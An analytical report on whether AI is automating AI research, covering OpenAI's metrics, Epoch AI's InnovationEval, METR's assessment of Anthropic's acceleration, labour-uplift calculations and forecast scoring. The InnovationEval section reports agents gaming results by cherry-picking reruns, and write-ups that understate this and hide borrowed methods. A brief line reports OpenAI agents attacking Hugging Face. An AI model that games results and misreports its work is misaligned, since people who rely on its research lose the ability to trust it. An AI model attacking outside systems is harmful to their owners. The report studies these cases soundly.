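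### More activity, few more experiments

Agents can write far more code without producing more discoveries. The November report lists lines of code changed and experiments among OpenAI's research outputs, alongside a general index of model capability. Only the index comes close to measuring whether the research worked, but it also rises when OpenAI buys more chips.

In September OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since it began tracking them in January 2025. Researchers had adopted Codex over the same period, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, which allows more experiments even if researchers work at the same speed.

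Experiments per researcher had almost levelled off by November, according to *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment (Grendel1209, 2026). The same charts showed researchers' use of coding tools growing by about 900% since July. Grendel1209 doubted that the growth in code per contributor meant an eightfold gain in productivity, as a naive reading would suggest, and argued that the data should make people less confident that AI was nearly doubling the pace of research at Anthropic.

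Agents could be useful even if the number of experiments stays flat, because researchers may be running larger or better-chosen experiments, or may have run out of chips. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck as agents take over the rest. If so, an eightfold increase in code could lead to only a small increase in progress. Counting discoveries would measure progress more directly. People can do this with OpenAI's mathematical proofs, but an improvement to a language model doesn't come with a proof that a computer can check.

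### InnovationEval

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether an agent can make a discovery in machine learning on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The agents had to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that improves a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Epoch AI compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

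GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access. They had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep trying until they succeeded or gave up.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower and seemed to copy earlier techniques. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that followed the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

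Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Random variation makes some runs score higher than others, so an agent that keeps the best of ten runs of a useless method can expect a result about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average. In its record, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Neither agent made clear in its write-up how much its methods drew on earlier work.

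The write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reader could have checked each sentence and still believed that the methods worked. Owen and Bye had to inspect the experiments themselves. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use an agent's research without checking it.

Models that knew about SDPO didn't match the original score either. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of having memorised the paper and got the highest score by partly reimplementing the technique, without mentioning SDPO in its account. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the score even though Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

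Those later attempts are the most relevant to OpenAI's intern, because implementing a method from a published paper is a reasonable job for an intern, while inventing one unaided is closer to the 2028 target. A supervisor might have spotted the agents' mistakes and redirected them, but InnovationEval didn't provide one.

### What one test case can show

SDPO is a single paper, so the 15% is not an estimate of the share of AI research that agents can do. An agent that could rediscover 30% of recent methods would still fail on a randomly chosen one 70% of the time. Adding more models helps less than adding more papers, because something peculiar to SDPO could make every model fail.

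The comparison also set a high standard for the agents, because SDPO worked well enough to publish and most ideas don't. A skilled researcher with the same instructions and 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either. Giving a group of people the same task would show how demanding InnovationEval's standard is.

The test also goes out of date quickly. Once a model has trained on the paper, Epoch AI can't use that paper to test whether the model would have had the idea. Testing the newest model fairly requires a method published after its training data ends, which leaves only a few months of papers to choose from.

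Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a broader test, a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges from the company Synthetic Sciences. Agents had 12 hours and powerful Nvidia chips, and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target. This makes it less likely that SDPO was just an unlucky choice, though 12 hours is short for research that may take people weeks.

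Checking was also a problem in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents on the whole process from an idea to a written paper. Its researchers concluded that an automated reviewer could not be trusted on its own. Reviewers who also examined the material behind the papers found three ways in which the research failed. The researchers did not think computing power was the bottleneck.

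### The March 2028 target

OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in September it reported "strong progress". It now describes the researcher as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). According to Kahn, the researcher would differ from the intern in being able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Pachocki told Heaven that he imagined a whole research lab in a data centre.

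These descriptions could fit systems of very different ability. A system that ran most experiments while people chose the projects might count as working "under human supervision", but it would fall far short of the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher. It might not reach Cotra's parity either, since OpenAI could still lose more by dismissing its people than by giving up its AI.

Pachocki's own measure, the 50% horizon on tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate, gives a rough idea of how far OpenAI is from its 2028 target. If the horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will grow from 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 to about 23 hours, or three working days, in March 2028. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in November, it will reach about 59 hours by then. With five-month doublings, agents would not have a 50% chance of finishing a month-long project unaided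 until about May 2029.

This calculation could easily be too pessimistic. It relies on two months of data from a changing mix of tasks and leaves out any further acceleration from AI doing more of the research. Agents may also not need such long horizons if, as Cotra suggested, teams of them can divide up large projects. But people currently do most of the planning at OpenAI, and researchers complained about the agents' judgement. March 2028 looks plausible for a supervised system that carries out most of the experiments, but too early for one that can run a research programme unsupervised.

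OpenAI may also slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In an essay Kahn describes, Pachocki expected progress to depend increasingly on whether companies could monitor their models, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Restrictions on one model don't necessarily stop the research, though. In August OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, those models' use of computing power fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

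## The measured speed-up of research at Anthropic

OpenAI's reports count what agents do, but they don't measure how much faster the company's models improve as a result. METR tried to measure this for Anthropic's models in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused most of the extra speed. This estimate led the AI Futures Project to move its dates forward.

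### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's scores for them.

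The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models the company never released. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

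The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The index also has no natural unit, so METR had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed to judge whether ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Other reasonable choices, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

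When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress, which would make the later change look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Most of METR's team still concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks.

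The data could also show a single jump. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong reader redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. That would still be a substantial speed-up, but a forecaster who extended the 1.9 figure would be counting part of the jump as permanent growth.

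### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but it guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this guess, and its staff had no consensus on the figure.

The interviews that METR could describe support different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Even if faster growth in training compute is ruled out, hiring or more computing power for experiments could still explain the speed-up.

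### Evidence withheld before a share sale

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic told METR that the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Midway through that work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

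The timing is another reason for caution. As Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such sale ever. Evidence that its models are improving quickly could attract investors, who cannot examine the withheld data. METR also has a reason not to criticise redactions, since it could lose future access. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

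Anthropic's earlier statements do not fit the suspicion that it was exaggerating its speed for investors. Brinsa recounts that the public version of the company's August risk report put the gain from AI at less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic therefore published a vaguer figure three months before the sale, although it had a more impressive one.

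The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was "well short" of that, and in its November filing for the share sale it said it might meet the threshold imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

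Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, also thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The figure of 1.9 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the policy compares progress with Anthropic's fastest sustained pace, while METR compared it with a period that may have been unusually slow for the company.

### Cotra's inference of a tenfold labour uplift

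To double the pace at which models improve, AI must make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that they would need to be about 10 times as productive, though she stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Her calculation has three steps.

The first separates software from computing power. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms, which make the same computing power go further. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, it still supplies 0.5 of a normal year's progress each year, so software must supply 1.5 instead of 0.5 for the total to reach 2. Software progress has to triple. If software normally supplies two thirds, it must go from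 0.67 to 1.67, which is 2.5 times as fast. In general, if software's normal share is s and overall progress speeds up by a factor A, software progress must speed up by

k = 1 + (A − 1)/s.

The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power they need to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. If labour has weight a, multiplying labour by U multiplies the pace of software progress by U^a. If labour and computing power are equally important, a is 0.5, so the uplift U is the square of the software speed-up. A speed-up of 2.5 therefore takes 6.25 times the labour. Because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain, Cotra widens the software range to 2–3, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

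The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. When research moves faster, people use up the easy improvements sooner and need ever more labour to keep up the new pace. An invented example shows how this could raise the required labour uplift from 6.25 to about 10. Suppose total research effort normally has to grow 40% a year to keep software improving steadily. At 2.5 times the normal pace, it has to grow by a factor of 1.4^2.5, or about 2.3, a year. Hiring and new chips still supply only 1.4, so after six months total effort falls short by a factor of about 1.3. Since labour has half the weight, labour uplift must rise by the square of that factor, about 1.66.

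The table leaves out the third step and shows how the answer changes with the assumptions in the first two. It uses three values for AI's effect on overall progress: Cotra's factor of 2, 1.7 from attributing 80% of METR's extra speed to AI, and 1.32 from attributing the same share when METR includes all developers.

| AI's effect on overall progress | Software's normal share | Necessary software speed-up | Uplift if labour has 55% of the weight | Uplift at 50% | Uplift at 40% |
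|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half | 3 | 7.4 | 9 | 15.6 |
| 2 | Two thirds | 2.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| 1.7 | Half | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| 1.7 | Two thirds | 2.05 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 1.32 | Half | 1.64 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 1.32 | Two thirds | 1.48 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The necessary uplift depends most on the estimate of AI's effect. Changing that estimate from 2 to 1.32 cuts the uplift by more than half in every column, and METR's data do not rule out either value. The more experiments matter relative to people, the more productive AI must have made people to produce the same result. So someone who accepts METR's figures and thinks computing power is the main bottleneck has to believe in a larger labour uplift than Cotra does.

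The uplift needed for a doubling also depends on what "doubling" means. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that it takes an uplift of about 3.5. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that labour has 55% of the weight, but he applies it to research as a whole and skips Cotra's first step. Adding that step, with the same weight, raises the required uplift to between 5.3 and 7.4.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with thinking, reading and meetings all ten times faster. This is more than the output of a ten-person team for each researcher, because ten people get in each other's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

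### Estimating uplift from merged code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to Kwa, the figure was 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of merged code by May 2026, up from a single-digit percentage before February 2025.

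Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI speeds up only coding. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. He expected this result to depend on whether researchers can substitute code for other work, but it hardly does. If they cannot, they shift their time to other tasks, so producing eight times as much code requires each hour of coding to be about 23 times as productive, and the uplift is 2.75. If they can, they code almost all day, each hour need be only about four times as productive, and the uplift is 3.07.

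The quality of the code changes the result more.

| Assumption | Labour uplift |
|---|---|
| All code is equally useful | 2.75–2.91 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.33–2.66 |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 1.84–2.08 |
| All code is equally useful, and AI makes other work 1.3 times faster | 3.2 |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree with some of his assumptions. He worries about code that nobody would have written by hand. For example, METR staff used AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project. The tool may have been nice to have, but it probably didn't speed up the project much.

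Cotra's 10 in October is four times the 2.5 in the spring. By Kwa's formula, coding alone would produce a tenfold uplift only if researchers wrote 100 times as much code as before AI, or about 27 times as much if coding had been 70% of their job. If output had doubled again by October, to 16 times the pre-AI level, a tenfold uplift would also have required AI to make the rest of their work about six times faster. On their own, Anthropic's published code figures do not support an uplift of 10. Either AI now helps a great deal with the rest of research, or it caused less of the speed-up than Cotra assumes.

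### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Cotra notes that her estimate of a tenfold speed-up is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls in October, their average answer was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. In the spring, their estimate had been about 4 times. METR's earlier experiments are a good reason to distrust such answers.

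In early 2025 METR ran a trial with open-source developers, randomly choosing the programming tasks on which they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes the slowdown partly to inexperience with the tools, which does not apply to Anthropic's staff. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

The same trial shows that counting lines of code can greatly overstate AI's effect on productivity. AI slowed the work down in the trial, but Kwa's central estimate is that ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they had it, with a 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57.

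METR could not simply repeat the experiment with better models, because by the time of its later study, which found the low speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, many developers were unwilling to do randomly chosen tasks without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay out of a trial, it will underestimate the average speed-up.

METR therefore turned to surveys. In results published in May (METR, 2026), technical workers thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable at the median, and had made them three times as fast. They recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial in which developers were slower with AI. The survey covered different people and measured a different quantity, so it does not directly contradict the trial, but respondents may still be overestimating how much those early tools helped.

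The trial gives a rough idea of how much to discount the staff reports. The developers estimated their speed at 1.5 times its actual value (1.2 divided by 0.8). If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the spring figure of 4 would fall to 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate from merged code, and October's 12 would fall to 8. People in METR's survey also reported a gain in speed at least 1.5 times their gain in value, because some of the extra work isn't worth much. Correcting for this as well would bring October's figure down to about 5. Nobody has tested whether these errors stay the same size as models improve, so the corrected figures are only illustrations.

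The Slack polls have problems that no correction factor can fix. Employees voted with emoji reactions, and the question was about their own work instead of the company's progress. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

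Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test: would Anthropic be just as happy if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee could work four hours for each hour that passed? According to the post, the answer in the spring was very likely no. An employee who writes code four times faster with AI could honestly report a fourfold gain that fails this test, because AI has not shortened meetings or waits for experiments by the same factor.

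### From delegation to self-improvement

A doubling of the pace does not mean that AI is improving itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as a system being able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

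Claude can write 80% of the code while researchers still choose every project, decide which results to believe and abandon the experiments that lead nowhere. To automate the research fully, Claude would have to take over those decisions too, and that change would barely show in a count of merged code. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads, and his projection, which Mowshowitz reproduces, has Claude leading the research by mid-2027.

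智东西 summarises some evidence that Anthropic has published about its models' research judgement. On one AI safety problem, Claude agents proposed hypotheses, then designed and ran the experiments. They closed 97% of the gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. In 64% of cases taken from records of real research, Anthropic's models chose a better next step than the human had. Both results are impressive, but the safety problem had a score to aim for, and choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than deciding which project should get a month of computing power. In April, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement.

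The work left to people could limit the speed-up, as it does in radiology. If nothing can substitute for that work, an uplift of 10 would mean AI had removed at least nine tenths of the time researchers used to spend.

Kwa's analysis suggests the limit is not that strict. If coding took half of researchers' time and they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could have used at most twice as much code. They merged eight times as much, so they seem to replace some careful thought with more attempts. This argument is weaker if much of the extra code is of little use.

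Computing power could be a harder limit. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint on a large speed-up. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power, so extra thinking would not help much. The Anthropic researcher who used to skip experiments because they took too long to implement was instead short of labour. Both accounts can be true, because AI can relieve a shortage of labour while experiments still wait for computing power.

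Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examines each link in the feedback loop in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). More capable models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating without additional chips only if the whole loop is strong enough.

He changed his mind most about the first link, because about two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced far more labour than he expected. He changed his mind only slightly about the second. METR's result counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing power, but not against the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will eventually cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover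 them without larger training runs. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

Davidson argues that there is still a case for an intelligence explosion even if AI contributed little to the speed-up. If progress doubled without much help from AI, and hiring and experiment compute did not grow unusually fast, research must have become easier than people thought. That would strengthen the third link, since each extra unit of effort would improve models more. He still thinks the evidence could point either way, and he is less convinced of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is.

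AI research could become much faster even if the loop is too weak to sustain an explosion. Kwa considers a case in which labour uplift reaches 3.5 and computing power grows eightfold over two years. The labour uplift alone would double the pace of research, and the extra computing power would multiply that by about 2.5, making research about five times as fast. The calculation leaves out ideas getting harder to find, so the real gain would be smaller.

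## Surveys and forecasting panels scored against events

Forecasts about an automated AI researcher come mostly from small groups who follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly. Surveys and panels collect the views of hundreds or thousands of people, including many who rarely think about timelines. Most expected AI to improve much more slowly on benchmarks than it did in 2025 and 2026, and very few expected it to solve famous mathematical problems so soon. They were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

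### Who answers the questions

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to its *FAQ*, in 2023 the project wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and paid those who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply. About 15% (2,778 people) answered. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often and expected human-level AI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

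AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey, from December 2024. AI Impacts did not publish the results until 2026, and by then many of the answers were out of date.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys described in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have top records in mostly geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Many of its questions have deadlines only a year or two away, so they can already be scored.

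The long-range dates have moved little since the older surveys. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a median of 2040–2050 for machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave the medians from AI Impacts' first two surveys, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third. The LEAP dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

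| Survey | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 |
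| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

### How wording changes the answers

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the median date for machines outperforming people at every task. The dates should be similar, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that outperformed people at every task could also do every occupation. AI Impacts assigns many of its questions to respondents at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of researcher. The word "occupation" probably makes people think of clients, colleagues and responsibility, while "task" suggests an isolated exercise.

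The dates also depend on how the organisers process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps need judgement. A date as distant as 2116 therefore depends partly on the shape of curve the analysts choose.

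LEAP had a different problem with a question about AI in 2030. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for actual progress. The institute first reported these estimates as the probabilities of the three scenarios. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. For example, a panellist might be certain that progress will fall just on the slow side, with 60% of the panel choosing "slow" and 40% "moderate". The correct answer for "slow" is then 60%, even though the panellist sees a 100% chance that most of the panel will choose it. The institute corrected its report.

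Even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option to choose.

### Benchmarks, working hours and revenue

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. In the table below, FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of programming contest problems.

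| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above every group's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6, all for the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in METR's May update |
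| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The two benchmark forecasts were far off. Three months before the forecast period ended, FrontierMath scores were already nearly three times what Todd had predicted, and most of the panel had predicted lower scores than he had.

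The time-horizon result is less clear. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, published on May 8, beat only the public's median and fell slightly short of the other two medians, although Todd writes that AI had already reached most people's forecast in April. METR's November results probably put the horizon above all three medians. If the 50% horizon is about 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 4 hours, assuming the same ten-to-one ratio as for Claude Opus 4.6.

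The panel's figures also show how fast its members assumed the horizon would grow. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling about every seven months, the long-run trend in METR's original paper. Todd's 6 hours requires a doubling about every four months, close to the faster recent trend. He says his earlier forecasts were too low because he didn't know whether the faster trend would last and often chose a figure halfway between the two trends.

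He also misread how benchmark scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, a straight-line forecast gives 10% after three more periods, while continued doubling gives 32%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, but at the low end a gain of two percentage points can be a sign of much larger gains to come.

Revenue also grew faster than most people predicted. The authors of *AI 2027*, whose scenario was otherwise somewhat ahead of events, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median for the end of 2026, $225 billion for the frontier companies, may turn out too high. If that means OpenAI and Anthropic, their revenue would have to keep growing at about seven times a year from July. It grew 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

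Todd's conclusion that almost everyone was too slow needs two qualifications. First, he scored the forecasts in October, when most of the deadlines were more than two months away. A forecast can be shown to be too slow as soon as AI passes the predicted figure, but it can't be shown to be too fast until its deadline, so scoring early overstates the share that were too slow. Old predictions of human-level AI have the opposite problem, because only the ones that were too early have expired. Second, Todd made at least one estimate that was too fast. Before METR tested Mythos Preview, he expected an 80% horizon of around 6 hours, about twice METR's figure.

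The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median answers to a large online survey about 2025 were close on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The respondents were far from typical, since they expected AI to beat people at every cognitive task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it earlier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

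### Researchers, superforecasters and company leaders

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on long-term risks. The superforecasters had their worst result on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

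Superforecasters' record in geopolitics may have encouraged them to expect little change, which is usually a good strategy for predicting whether a government will fall this year but works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months. They have since adjusted their forecasts more than the experts have. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Todd's ranking of the groups therefore fits their old forecasts better than their current ones.

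Company leaders made the opposite mistake and expected progress too early. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both predictions as missed, along with Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

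Of the five forecasts the site had settled by August 2026, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 came true. This 20% success rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general, because the site chooses the loudest predictions. Its verdicts also depend on its grading rules. For example, it judged Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast by the number of radiologists, although he had predicted that AI would outperform them at reading scans.

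Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18. Amodei's forecast nearly fits this rule at Anthropic, where Claude wrote over 80% of merged code by May 2026, 14 months after he spoke. That is short of the 90% he forecast, and other companies may be further behind. Altman's forecast also looks more late than wrong at his own company, where in June 2026 agents began running for more total time than people worked. Neither figure shows that agents changed the output of ordinary companies.

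Todd's rule of tripling the predicted wait doesn't work for every technology or every leader. In 2019 Musk expected a million robotaxis in 2020. Tripling the wait gives 2022, when Tesla still had none. The rule is better suited to software that AI companies can use in their own offices than to cars.

### The largest miss

The researchers' forecasts were furthest from the truth in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and before 2026 people had solved only one. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it,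 though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds, AI took less than two years to do what the researchers expected to take about 29, and their forecast would be too long by a factor of about 17. Herbert Simon's forecast about chess, one of the best-known failures in AI, was too short by a factor of four.

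Other forecasters were closer, partly because they were answering easier questions.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Median of 60% |
| Todd | AI makes a breakthrough of this kind by December 2027 | 7% |
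| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |

The last forecast comes from *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus. Although the question uses the strictest definition in the table, its 17 forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance of a solution before 2030.

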